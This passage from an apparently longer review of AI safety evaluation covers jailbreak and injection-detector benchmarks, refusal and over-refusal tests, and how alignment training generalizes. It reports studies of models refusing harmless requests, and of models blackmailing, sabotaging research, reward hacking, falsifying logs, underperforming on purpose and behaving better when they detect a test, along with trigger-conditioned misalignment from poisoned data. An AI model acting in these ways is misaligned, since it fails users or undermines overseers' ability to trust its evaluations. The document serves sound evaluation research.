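Qwen3Guard's drop is real, but the new prompts are also a different kind of request from the public ones. A typical JailbreakBench prompt is an explicit request for something harmful, such as a phishing email. One of the new prompts is a request for a late refund because the customer's grandmother has died. Another is a question about which household chemicals should never be mixed, and the paper's error rates imply that a guard model was supposed to block prompts in that category. A guard model that allows these prompts may be correctly applying its own definition of harm. Young's annotators largely agreed with each other on the labels, but those labels could still conflict with the policy that a guard model was trained on.

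Errors on the public prompts also suggest that difficulty matters. Across all the models, the error rate ranged from 9% to 28% across categories of JailbreakBench prompts, but was 57% for jailbreaks posted online in 2022 and 2023. Both collections were public, so a prompt is not necessarily easy just because it is public.

There is direct evidence of contamination for other detectors. *Independent Jailbreak Datasets for LLM Guardrail Evaluation*, which describes two datasets made for a thesis, reports that on average over 65% of the prompts in common attack-testing tools were also in the training data of the classifiers under test, including ProtectAI's. None of the three classifiers it names is among Young's ten models, so this finding makes contamination plausible for Qwen3Guard but doesn't establish it.

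A better test would pair each public prompt with a new one that makes an equally explicit request of the same type on a different subject. If both sets had the same proportion of each label and people found them equally easy to classify, a much lower score on the new set would suggest that the model had memorized the public prompts or learned their particular wording. A third set that gave more plausible reasons for each request would then measure the effect of difficulty.

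Young suggests that Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B or LlamaGuard-3-1B may be better than Qwen3Guard where new attacks are likely. They were the most accurate on the new prompts, at 49.7% and 51.0%, but over the whole test both got about a third of the harmless prompts wrong, compared with 9% for Qwen3Guard. The new set has too few harmless prompts for these errors to lower their scores much. The reversal shows that Qwen3Guard misses many prompts of this kind, but it is weak evidence that either alternative would work better in a product, where most messages are harmless. Granite's 6.5-point drop is also within the sampling error for the new prompts, which is about eight points.

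### A collapse from 1.000 to 0.000

In *GuardNet*, a June 2026 study of a small detector, Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues reported an even larger drop for another system, ProtectAI's prompt injection classifier. Its detection F1 was 1.000 on 50 prompts generated by a language model, including injections, jailbreaks and harmless prompts, but 0.000 on 200 prompts from JailbreakBench. They interpret this as evidence that the classifier had memorized public attacks and failed completely on new ones.

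The two tests measure different things, however. The JailbreakBench prompts are plain requests, half of them harmful, with no attempt to override a model's instructions. A classifier built to detect such attempts should not flag them, even when one directly requests a defamatory article. ProtectAI's classifier came close to this, flagging about 1% of the harmless requests and none of the harmful ones. Its AUROC of 0.600 shows only a slight tendency to score harmful requests higher.

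The score of 0.000 also comes from an unequal comparison. If half the prompts in a test set are harmful, a detector that flags every prompt has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1), or 0.667. Any detector with an adjustable threshold can reach that score by flagging everything, so the 0.000 must come from a fixed threshold, even though Neves and colleagues describe the scores as the best that each detector reached at any threshold. Their own detector, GuardNet, scored 0.714 at its best threshold, only slightly above the 0.667 from flagging everything.

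Memorization may still have helped ProtectAI's classifier on the first 50 prompts. Neves and colleagues acknowledge that the language model that generated these prompts may have reproduced known attacks, and the thesis found overlap between ProtectAI's training data and common test prompts. But the collapse on JailbreakBench doesn't show memorization, because a detector that had learned to recognize injections perfectly could do just as badly. To test for memorization, researchers would need injections written after the classifier's release, mixed with harmless text in the same format. The collapse does show that operators who are also concerned about direct requests for harmful content would need another filter alongside this classifier.

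### Opponents who adapt

Defenses that pass fixed tests have often failed against opponents who adapt to the defense. An opponent who defeats the finished system proves that the system has a weakness someone with the same resources can find. If nobody succeeds, the test supports a claim of robustness only against opponents with similar skill, access and time.

The share of attempts that succeed depends on how long the attackers keep trying, so it doesn't estimate how often attacks will succeed in normal use. Two systems can be compared fairly if the attackers have the same resources for each and start from scratch each time.

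Researchers often save the successful attacks and try them on other systems, which turns an adaptive test into a fixed one. If every saved attack defeated system A, then A starts with a score of zero and system B will probably look safer, just as model B did on the questions that A got wrong. Once A's developers train on those attacks, the bias can instead favor A, which may block every saved attack while remaining vulnerable to an attacker who searches for new ones.

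## Choosing prompts for refusal tests

A refusal benchmark measures the share of a fixed set of prompts that a model declines to answer. If all the prompts are harmful, a program that refuses every prompt scores 100%. Harmfulness ratings of a model's replies have the same weakness. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), which compared successive releases of several models, the Claude models' low harmfulness ratings came partly from their high refusal rates.

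Evaluators need harmless prompts as well as harmful ones to tell a careful model from one that refuses everything. Researchers call refusing a harmless prompt over-refusal. Models answer nearly all ordinary prompts, so evaluators usually test for over-refusal by writing harmless prompts that look harmful.

### What harmless lookalikes changed

Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 harmless questions for *XSTest*. The questions are of ten types, including figurative uses of violent words and questions about crimes in video games. They then created 200 harmful counterparts by changing as few words as possible. The table gives the share of each set that the models fully refused. A system prompt is a set of instructions that a developer places before the conversation.

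| Model | Harmful | Harmless | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, original system prompt | 99.5% | 38.0% | 61.5 |
| Llama 2 70B, no system prompt | 97.5% | 14.0% | 83.5 |
| GPT-4 | 97.5% | 6.4% | 91.1 |
| Mistral 7B, safety prompt | 87.5% | 9.6% | 77.9 |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 23.5% | 0.8% | 22.7 |

Llama 2 with its original system prompt ranks first on the harmful questions alone, but fourth of five on the difference between its refusal rates for harmful and harmless questions, behind GPT-4 and even the Mistral model with a safety prompt. The difference counts both kinds of error equally, which is debatable. Röttger and colleagues think that many applications should accept some over-refusal in return for much better safety. But Llama 2 refused only 2 percentage points more of the harmful questions than GPT-4, and 32 points more of the harmless ones. With equal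 numbers of each, its extra caution is worthwhile only if answering a harmful question is at least 16 times as bad as refusing a harmless one.

Röttger and colleagues attribute most of the over-refusal to oversensitivity to particular words. They also warn that each of their question types can reveal a weakness in a model but can't prove a general strength.

### Refusing more of everything

Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) used language models to write the lookalikes in *OR-Bench*. One model wrote harmful requests and rewrote each into five harmless ones, and three other models voted on whether the results were safe. This produced 80,000 prompts on ten subjects. Cui and colleagues then picked about 1,000 that several leading models had refused, and added 600 harmful prompts.

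Across 32 models, those that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more of the hard harmless ones. The rank correlation was 0.89, where 1 would mean an identical order. Successive releases of GPT-3.5 Turbo show the same pattern. The first refused 57% of the hard harmless prompts. The last refused 13% of them, but it also refused only 62% of the harmful prompts.

Part of the correlation may come from mislabeled prompts. In a check against human experts, the voting models accepted 16% of harmful prompts as safe. Cui and colleagues calculate that if 10% of the candidates were harmful, 1.8% of the accepted prompts would be too. That is about 1,450 of the 80,000, more than the whole hard subset. This is an upper limit, because the true share of harmful candidates was below 10%. But selecting prompts that models refuse would favor the harmful ones, and any that were included would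 count against models that correctly refuse them.

Despite the correlation, models differ in how many more harmless prompts they refuse when they refuse more harmful ones. When Cui and colleagues told GPT-3.5 Turbo to be both helpful and safe, its refusal rate rose by about 35 percentage points on harmful prompts and 55 points on harmless ones. For Mistral Large, the increases were about 20 and 10 points.

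Newer models score close to the maximum on XSTest but not on the later suites. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested six models in August 2026. FalseReject is a newer set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

| Model | XSTest, harmless | OR-Bench, hard | FalseReject | HarmBench, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 32.8% | 45.2% | 98.4% |
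| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 25.9% | 36.7% | 94.2% |
| Claude Opus 5, including blocked prompts | 1.6% | 23.6% | 28.7% | 94.3% |
| Claude Opus 5, written refusals only | 0.4% | 6.2% | 15.7% | 59.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 19.3% | 27.1% | 91.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 9.9% | 26.3% | 71.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 7.0% | 15.2% | 82.2% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 refuses 2% or 45% of harmless prompts, depending on who wrote them. The two rows for Opus 5 differ because a separate filter stops some prompts before the model finishes a reply. Opus 5 refuses the fewest HarmBench requests of the six models if evaluators count only the refusals the model writes, but the second most if they also count blocked prompts. Users encounter the filter and the model together, so only the combined figure describes the product.

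The rank correlation between the OR-Bench and HarmBench columns is again 0.89 with the blocked prompts included. The old pattern seems to persist, though six models are too few for a precise estimate and Jordan doesn't break down GPT-5.6 Sol's smaller number of blocks by suite.

### Matched questions about proteins

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 141 questions about protein design. The questions come in sets of three, with the same task applied to different targets: a human protein, a protein from a dangerous pathogen (borderline), and a toxin or a protein from a more tightly controlled pathogen (dual-use). A separate set contains 15 explicit requests for something harmful.

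| Model | All 141 questions | Human protein | Dual-use | Explicitly harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 91.5% | 95.3% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 76.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.0% | 33.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 3.0% | 81.7% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.8% | 3.8% | 17.0% | 96.0% |

Kimi K2.6 has the highest overall refusal rate, but it refuses dual-use questions only 4 points more often than questions about human proteins. Grok 4.20 ranks seventh in overall refusal but has the largest difference between these two rates, at 79 points. The overall rate rose by 16 points from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7, mostly because 4.7 refused more questions about human proteins. Both versions refused every dual-use question.

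The choice of harmful prompts also matters. Whether a model should refuse the dual-use questions is debatable, because they have a legitimate research purpose. Gemini 3.1 Pro barely discriminates when measured against those questions, with a difference of 13 points, but its difference is 92 points when measured against the explicitly harmful prompts. Grok leads Kimi by a wide margin on either measure.

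### A filter that caught every attack

Blocking a message with a filter has the same effect as a refusal by the model, so filters can over-refuse too. A prompt-injection classifier published by the company deepset caught 98% of 60 injections and flagged none of 56 legitimate prompts on the test portion of deepset's own dataset.

Akhi also ran deepset's classifier on the synthetic dataset with held-out attack types, where it caught all 811 attacks but also flagged 332 of the 418 harmless prompts (79%). ProtectAI's classifier caught 743 of the attacks (92%), according to the results by category, and flagged 11 of the harmless prompts (3%). A buyer who saw only the results on attacks would choose deepset's classifier. If 1% of incoming messages were attacks and the rest resembled these harmless prompts, nearly 99% of its alarms would be false.

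| Type of harmless prompt | Number | Flagged by deepset's classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Task with a quoted document and a harmless instruction | 322 | 322 |
| Factual question | 68 | 2 |
| Prompt containing attack words such as "ignore" | 20 | 1 |
| Prompt in another language | 8 | 7 |

The prompts with attack words were supposed to be the difficult ones, and the classifier got 19 of the 20 right. If Akhi had tested only those and the factual questions, the false positive rate would have been 3%. The classifier failed on harmless prompts laid out like many of the attacks. All 322 contain both a quoted document and an extra instruction, so we can't tell from the results which of the two triggered the false alarms.

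### Averages over many subjects

Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *SORRY-Bench*, found that ten earlier datasets together had more than three times as many prompts about fraud as about self-harm. An average over such a collection mostly reflects the common subjects. Their own benchmark has 440 harmful requests, ten in each of 44 categories, and they ran it on 56 models. On average, the models refused more than half of the requests in 36 categories, but the rates varied widely:

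| Category | Result |
|---|---|
| Harassment, child-related crimes, sexual crimes | Models refused 89% to 91% on average |
| Sexually explicit content | GPT-4o refused all ten requests |
| Advice on adult topics | Claude and Gemini models refused nearly all, and GPT-4o answered most |
| Legal advice | Most models usually answered, but Gemini 1.5 Flash refused all ten |

Some of these differences reflect policy. OpenAI's published rules allow discussion of adult topics, so GPT-4o follows those rules when it answers prompts on them, even though answering lowers its score. Xie and colleagues suggest that users of the benchmark ignore the categories they consider acceptable.

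An average refusal rate can hide a model's failure in one category, even when all categories have equal weight. In a test with 44 categories of ten requests each, a model that answers every request in one category and refuses all the others still refuses 430 of 440, or 97.7%.

For example, four Claude models together refused 93.1% of the borderline protein questions. They refused 100% in seven of the eight subjects but only 35% in the eighth, which was writing scripts to process biological data. That subject supplies just five of the 47 borderline questions, so it lowers the average by only seven points, and the average alone doesn't reveal the difference. The totals imply that Opus 4.6 refused about a fifth of the scripting questions. Weidener and colleagues can't tell whether the lower refusal rate for scripting is a gap in the safeguards or a deliberate judgment that such scripts are less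 dangerous.

SORRY-Bench has no harmless requests, so it can't detect over-refusal. Gemini Pro refused 67% of its requests, and Gemini 1.5 refused 93%. On OR-Bench's hard harmless prompts, Gemini 1.0 Pro refused 10% and Gemini 1.5 Pro refused 88%. The 88% is inflated if, as is likely, Gemini 1.5 Pro was one of the models used to pick the prompts. Even so, much of the improvement on SORRY-Bench may have come from refusing more requests of all kinds, including harmless ones.

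### The same requests in other languages

Xie and colleagues also translated all 440 requests into five languages. The table gives refusal rates for six of the eight models they tested on the translations, calculated from the reported share of requests each model fulfilled.

| Model | English | French | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 84% | 79% | 62% |
| Gemma 7B | 82% | 74% | 26% |
| Llama 3 8B | 78% | 73% | 45% |
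| GPT-4o | 70% | 68% | 69% |
| Llama 3 70B | 65% | 57% | 31% |
| Mistral 7B | 33% | 26% | 82% |

Gemma's refusal rate was 12 points higher than GPT-4o's in English but 43 points lower in Tamil. Testing in French would have shown only a small part of the problem.

Mistral's apparent improvement in Tamil has a different cause. Mistral struggled with the language, and SORRY-Bench counts any reply that doesn't help with the request as a refusal, even nonsense. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) avoids this by counting unclear replies separately. It gave four open-weight models the same 100 harmful requests in English and Somali. For three of them, most of the Somali replies were incoherent, off-topic or otherwise unclear. The study therefore interprets its results as a gap in explicit refusals, not as a measure of how often the models gave harmful help.

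Including harmless prompts in a refusal test helps to tell a loss of safety from a loss of ability. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) measured refusal of harmful and harmless prompts separately in each language. In languages with less training text, models often answered both kinds of prompt, so the drop in refusals wasn't simply a failure to follow instructions. Harmful and harmless prompts still produced distinguishable activations in those languages.

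A test set in many languages can still leave out the ones where models are weakest. That study used PolyRefuse, which covers 14 languages from several families. According to *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026), only one of them, Yoruba, is truly short of digital text and language tools.

### Chat and tool use

An agent can cause harm by sending messages or running code, so its refusal rate in chat may not predict what it will do with tools. Evaluators can test this by making the same requests in both settings, but not by comparing results from different tasks. For example, Weidener and colleagues cite a test called ABLE, in which three of six models refused every task when they had to use protein-design software. Their own questions are different and need only a written answer, so comparing the two results doesn't show whether tools make a model more or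 less willing to help.

The comparison should cover the model's decision on each request as well as the totals. Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests in chat and 80 with tools. With tools, it may have carried out ten requests that it refused in chat and made the same decision on the rest. Or it may have carried out 20 that it refused in chat and refused the ten that it answered in chat, in which case 30 decisions changed between settings.

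The system prompt should stay the same where possible, because agents often come with their own. In XSTest, the system prompt alone raised Llama 2's refusal of harmless questions from 14% to 38%. Graders also need to read the tool calls, since a model can write a refusal after it has taken a harmful step. A harmless task that needs the same tools shows whether the model can do the job. If it fails that task too, its failure on the harmful one is weak evidence of refusal. Misconduct that an agent starts on its own needs a different kind of test, because no user has asked for it.

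### Building a balanced test

1. **Decide what the model should refuse.** Write the policy first, and have at least two people label each prompt by it. Requests on which they disagree belong in a borderline group with its own score.
2. **Write matched pairs.** Each harmful request needs a harmless one with the same format, similar length and much of the same vocabulary. Add a random sample of ordinary messages, because lookalikes can't show how often real users get refused.
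3. **Fill every category.** Ten pairs are too few. A model that refuses 74% of the harmful requests in a category would still refuse ten out of ten about 5% of the time. With 50 pairs, a perfect result is about as unlikely for a model that refuses 94%.
4. **Translate both halves of each pair.** Include at least one language with little training text, and have native speakers check the translations. Label replies as refusals, answers or unclear.
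5. **Repeat the requests with tools.** Use simulated accounts and files, so that a harmful action has no real effect.
6. **Keep related prompts together.** If developers will tune on some of the prompts, use a grouped split, with each pair and all its translations and tool versions in one group.
7. **Vary the wording and repeat each prompt.** In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026), a harmless decision task offered Claude Opus 5.5 a gamble and a sure option. A safety filter refused 89% of calls when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure option did.
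8. **Check how the grader recognizes refusals.** Jordan found that searching for typical opening phrases put GPT-5 mini's refusal rate at 33%, against 21% when two other models judged the full replies. For Opus 5, the phrase search gave 7% and the judges 12%.
9. **Report the two refusal rates separately for each category, language and setting.** The lowest refusal rate on harmful requests and the highest on harmless ones should appear next to the averages.

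With ten categories of 50 pairs, four languages and two settings, one pass takes 8,000 conversations. Jordan's first round of screening used about 46,000.

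## Testing alignment training far from its training scenarios

Developers also train language models not to lie, sabotage or blackmail on their own initiative. They can write only a limited number of dilemmas for this training, and the finished model will encounter others. The important split is therefore between the situations in the training data and those in the test. A test that resembles the training data shows whether the model learned the behavior it was trained on, but developers need tests with a different format, subject and kind of misconduct to find out whether it will behave well elsewhere.

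### Training on dilemmas like the test

Kutasov and colleagues compared training Claude Sonnet 4 on data close to the test scenarios with training it on data far from them. They mainly tested the model on the blackmail scenarios and two similar sets, in which it can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. On average, the model took the unethical option 22% of the time.

Researchers had Claude write tens of thousands of similar scenarios, then trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which it did not take the unethical option. The rate of unethical choices fell only to 15%. Next, they generated new responses under instructions such as to be honest and follow established norms, and removed the instructions before training. These responses more often explained the model's ethical reasons, and the rate fell to about 3%. With about 85 million tokens of such data instead of 30 million,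 the rate fell to about 1%.

A much smaller dataset that less closely resembled the three scenario tests produced equally good results on them. It consists of 3 million tokens of chat in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. The model trained on it also did better on an automated assessment that covers a wider range of misconduct. The three scenario tests alone would not have shown this difference.

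| Training data | Who faces the dilemma | Format | Rate of misconduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar scenarios, good conduct only | The AI | Agent with a goal | 22% → 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with ethical reasons | The AI | Agent with a goal | 22% → 3%, or about 1% with more data |
| Advice on dilemmas | The user | Chat | 22% → about 1% |
| Documents on Claude's constitution, and stories about well-behaved AIs | Characters, if anyone | Articles and fiction | 65% → 19% (blackmail only) |

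The last row comes from a separate experiment with a different starting rate. The constitution is Anthropic's account of how Claude should behave. Many of the stories were about ordinary conversations, and none were written specifically about blackmail, so these documents are further from the test than the advice is.

The advice data is closer to the blackmail test than its format suggests. The procedure that generated its prompts began with a summary of the worrying behavior, which was a willingness to take extreme action to advance the model's own interests. The users in these prompts could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, much like the model in the blackmail test.

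Unfamiliar data is also not enough by itself. In the last step of the procedure, Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution better. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped that step, the misconduct rate was 19%. They also compared many versions of the training data on the scenario tests, so the rates for the best versions are probably a little too low.

Two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, were also trained on scenarios like the test. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in testing, and Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such scenarios, scored 0% on the scenario tests. But in situations far from the training scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5. The two models also differ in other ways, so this comparison alone can't show that the training data caused the gap. The experiments on Sonnet 4 are better evidence because they started from the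 same model.

Kutasov and colleagues think direct training makes sense for a narrow fault, such as susceptibility to one jailbreak. But they saw blackmail as a symptom of a broader problem, which direct training could hide without fixing.

### Aligned and misaligned documents

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested the effect of training on documents, with a control that the Anthropic experiments lacked. Midtraining is an extra stage between pretraining and later training. The researchers made three versions of a model about the size of o4-mini. They trained one on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose an aligned action, another on the same number about AIs that choose a misaligned one, and the third on neither. All three then had the same training in reasoning, mathematics and code, with no safety training.

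| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions used to create the documents | Aligned documents best, misaligned documents worst |
| Multiple-choice questions based on an AI safety textbook | Same order, smaller differences |
| Seven chat tests | Aligned and misaligned documents similar on five; both at least as good as no documents on all seven |
| Agent tests | No significant difference on average |

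On most of the chat tests, misaligned documents helped about as much as aligned ones, so the aligned content can't explain the improvement on those tests. On one benchmark of difficult tradeoffs, the misaligned documents helped more. The researchers would have missed this if they had compared the aligned documents only with no documents, or if they had looked only at the multiple-choice results, which suggest that aligned documents make a model safer.

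OpenAI suggests that reading about alignment in any form may make the subject more prominent to the model, which then learns good behavior more easily in later training. The documents might also have made the model better at noticing tests, which the experiment did not measure.

These results don't contradict Anthropic's. The two studies nearly share one test, a blackmail scenario, and there the aligned documents did better than the misaligned ones in OpenAI's study too. Anthropic's documents described a particular character and its principles, while OpenAI's described AIs choosing between two actions. Anthropic also followed the documents with training for harmlessness. OpenAI tested one model on one collection of documents, without safety training, so its finding is weak evidence against training on documents in general.

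### From chat to agents

Safety training in chat can fix a model's chat behavior but leave its agent behavior largely unchanged. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied models that had learned to reward hack, or exploit flaws in how a task is scored. These models also became misaligned in other ways, such as sabotaging safety research. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that after safety training on chat-like prompts, their misalignment fell to zero on chat tests, but up to 70% of it remained on agent tests. The 70% is the highest figure from several tests, so the average was lower.

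Kutasov and colleagues give a similar explanation for the blackmail by Claude 4 models. Nearly all the safety training data at the time was chat without tools. When they added tool definitions and more varied system prompts to some of the chat exercises, misconduct on the scenario tests fell faster during training, even though the tools were useless for the tasks.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that there is little reason to expect answers about hypothetical situations to predict an agent's actions. A questionnaire might tell a model that its replacement arrives tomorrow and ask whether it would secretly copy itself. An agent in that position would see emails, chats about lunch, a fire safety policy and a folder of files. It would have to work out that a replacement was coming and that copying was possible,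 then act through a series of commands instead of picking an answer. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their evidence preliminary and the question open.

Training on chat can also greatly improve how models behave as agents. *SIGMA* (2026) reports that training on single-turn conversations about alignment dilemmas reduced the average misconduct rate on Agentic Misalignment, a set of agent scenarios, from 79.1% to 3.8% when the model learned from example responses, and to 9.0% when it learned from rewards. Training on STAR-1, a curated set of safety examples, left the rate at 27.2%. The test differed from the single-turn training in format but less in subject, since both involve alignment dilemmas.

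A version of the SIGMA training that scored responses only against a rubric reduced harm on AgentHarm, which measures whether agents carry out harmful requests, but had no useful effect on Agentic Misalignment. Developers therefore can't rely on a single agent test. They have to measure performance on each one separately, just as they have to measure refusals in chat separately from refusals with tools.

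### Testing close to the bad data

Tests far from the training scenarios can also miss misconduct that a model learned from part of its training data, because the misconduct may appear only in tests that resemble that part.

Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, such as how to make a quick buck. But 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when the question was how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, and 8.7% were misaligned when the prompt was a remark about being bored on a fishing trip.

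The effect was stronger with computer code. GPT-4o was trained on a mixture of 80% ordinary helpful conversations and 20% code with hidden security flaws. Afterward, under 0.4% of its answers to ordinary questions were misaligned. This rose to 22.3% on the same questions when a system prompt told the model to format its answer as a piece of Python text, even though the questions had nothing to do with programming.

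Training on good data afterwards reduced misaligned answers much more than mixing in good data had. A model trained first on only flawed code, then on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation, gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time with the Python instruction. That was still about ten times the rate without the instruction.

These are small experiments with deliberately bad data. They show that a developer who knows which data is suspect should test with prompts that share its subject and format. Without that knowledge, a developer is unlikely to guess the right prompts.

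Alignment training can also be tested by training the model further. Jose and Stastny (*Shallow Beliefs*, 2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B on about 56,000 documents that present reward hacking as an acceptable way to help developers find flaws. They hoped this belief would keep the model from becoming misaligned if it later learned to reward hack.

After training on the documents, the model showed the intended belief in every behavioral test. It spoke well of reward hacking, applied the idea to related tasks and held to it in debates. Jose and Stastny then trained it on coding problems whose tests it could pass only by cheating. Its misalignment scores afterwards ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 in four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 in five runs without the documents. The documents therefore made the outcome worse, although the earlier tests had suggested success. Telling the model during the coding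 training that reward hacking was acceptable did prevent the wider misalignment.

### When the model can recognize a test

All these comparisons assume that a model behaves the same in a test as in real use. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell the two apart. If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, changing the split won't correct the score, because the prompts on both sides are still tests.

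Suppose a model recognizes 80% of test prompts as tests and always behaves well on those, but misbehaves 10% of the time on everything else. It will misbehave on 0.2 × 10% = 2% of test prompts. If it mistakes 5% of real conversations for tests, it will misbehave in 0.95 × 10% = 9.5% of real conversations. Holding out half the test prompts by topic or date will again give a rate of about 2%, unless that half is harder to recognize as tests.

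Models are good at recognizing tests. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark on which leading models distinguished tests from real use with an AUROC of up to 0.83, or 0.95 for agent transcripts. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that the UK AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests correctly 80% of the time, compared with 72% for its predecessor. But Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%, so counting such remarks would have suggested that awareness was falling.

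*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) probed the internal activations of six open models. At the best layer, a probe separated test prompts from real users' prompts with an AUROC above 0.7 for every model. The models rarely mentioned a test in their responses, and the probe's scores hardly predicted when they would. That weak relationship is partly unavoidable, because at least 93.9% of each model's responses contained no sign of awareness. The test prompts also differed from the users' prompts in subject and style, though Heidari and colleagues built the probe from pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they mentioned a test or a real user.

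Recognizing a test doesn't always change what a model does. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study in which stated awareness of being tested had limited effect on behavior. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested much more often than earlier models did, with only modest effects on its behavior so far. Still, Heidari and colleagues recount that one outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

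### Training against covert actions

In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research studied training against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately underperforming. Their work illustrates how such training is harder to test when a model suspects it is being tested. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, report that OpenAI's o3 sometimes wrote in its reasoning that a scenario looked like an alignment test, and that this affected how often it misbehaved.

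o3's remarks about being tested became more common during an earlier stage that trained it only for capabilities. The share of alignment tests on which it showed this awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%, even though none of the training tasks were alignment scenarios. Keeping the test scenarios out of training therefore did not stop the model from learning to recognize them.

They also compared the model at the end of that stage with the released o3, which had gone through alignment training. Metagaming here means reasoning about how someone might score or monitor the model.

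| Scenario | Misconduct, before → after | Metagaming, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a log to avoid a penalty | 95.2% → 0.7% | 54.9% → 2.7% |
| Underperforming because high scores block deployment | 1.7% → 10.8% | 23.5% → 54.5% |

In the log scenario, training seems to have worked almost perfectly, but Schoen and Nitishinskaya don't yet know whether the model now behaves well for good reasons or has only stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight. In the other scenario, both rates rose. A developer who tested only one scenario would get a misleading view of the training.

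### Making tests more like real use

Evaluators can reduce the difference between tests and real use by building tests from real conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method that removes the old model's last response from a past conversation and has the new model write its own. When asked to classify conversations, GPT-5.2 labeled 5.4% of real ones, 5.1% of simulated ones and almost 100% of those from traditional benchmarks as tests. The benchmarks named as examples test coding, so the percentage may be lower for safety benchmarks.

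The method also produces forecasts that developers can check after release. For 20 kinds of undesirable behavior, the predicted rate was typically within a factor of 1.5 of the actual rate. When the method is used to test agents, another language model has to simulate the tools' responses, because rerunning old commands on live systems would be dangerous. When that model had access to the original files and past tool responses, a classifier could no longer distinguish simulated sessions from real ones.

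The method can't replace invented scenarios. It misses behavior that occurs less than about once in 200,000 messages, and old conversations may not include what users will ask a more capable model to do. Blackmail over a planned shutdown is unlikely to come up in a sample of ordinary chats.

The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) treats a model's awareness of being tested as a separate case when it comes from the task itself. A model may reasonably suspect a test when it gets an unusually high-stakes task. If real users will give it the same tasks, it should be about as suspicious in deployment, so the test is still informative.

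Evaluators can check whether safety evaluations are realistic by comparing how often a model mentions being tested in them and in real traffic. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) makes this comparison and reports similar rates for every evaluation except the jailbreak one. A much higher rate in the evaluations would suggest that they are unrealistic. Similar rates are only mildly reassuring, because a model can recognize a test without mentioning it.

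### Reserving tests and reporting distance

Developers should reserve some assessments that they don use for any training decision. A team that tries 20 datasets and keeps the one with the best score on an assessment has used that assessment to choose its training data, even if the data contains none of the assessment's scenarios. The reserved assessments should include agent tasks and kinds of misconduct that the training data doesn't cover, and the team should run them only after fixing the training method. If a bad result leads to changes in training, that assessment becomes a development test, and the team needs a new one for the final check.

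Researchers should report how far the test is from the training data alongside the score. Useful details include who faces the dilemma, whether the model can act or only answer, which kinds of misconduct appear in both sets, and whether anyone used the test to choose training data. For the advice dataset, researchers would report that the test's format and the person facing the dilemma were new, that both training and test involved evading oversight, and that they had compared datasets on the same test.

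## Running and reporting a split comparison

A split gap is informative only if the two scores were produced in the same way except for the split. Evaluators can get close to that in six steps.

1. Remove duplicates. Delete exact copies, then look for near-copies. Goehausen and Sousa (2026), in *Gate AI*, an evaluation of a company's own prompt-attack detector, cut each prompt into overlapping five-character strings. They counted two prompts as near-duplicates if the prompts had about 80% of their distinct strings in common. They then put near-duplicates in one group, which prevents the same leakage as deleting them. If copies have conflicting labels, a person should decide which is right.
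2. Label every example with its groups, such as its question, person, template, source, attack type and date.
3. Assign whole groups to training or test. Groups can join up: if one prompt comes from the same template as a second, and the second is a near-duplicate of a third, all three belong on the same side.
4. Tune on training groups only. Set aside some of the training groups, and use them to choose settings, layers and thresholds. If these come from a random sample of training rows instead, tuning will favor settings that exploit the overlap.
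5. Score the same method under at least two splits. Retrain it for each one, with the same tuning procedure and the same number of training examples.
6. Report each group or domain separately, with its numbers of positive and negative examples.

In step 5, each trained model must be tested only on the test set from its own split, because the other split's test set may contain rows the model was trained on. Bayizere split the first version of the KinyaMed data in two ways and found that 89% of the rows in one test set appeared word for word in the other split's training data.

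A gap of zero can also be uninformative. Goehausen and Sousa point out that if the data contain no groups, a grouped split is just another random split. Equal scores then don't show that a detector works on data unlike its training data.

### Matching the label balance

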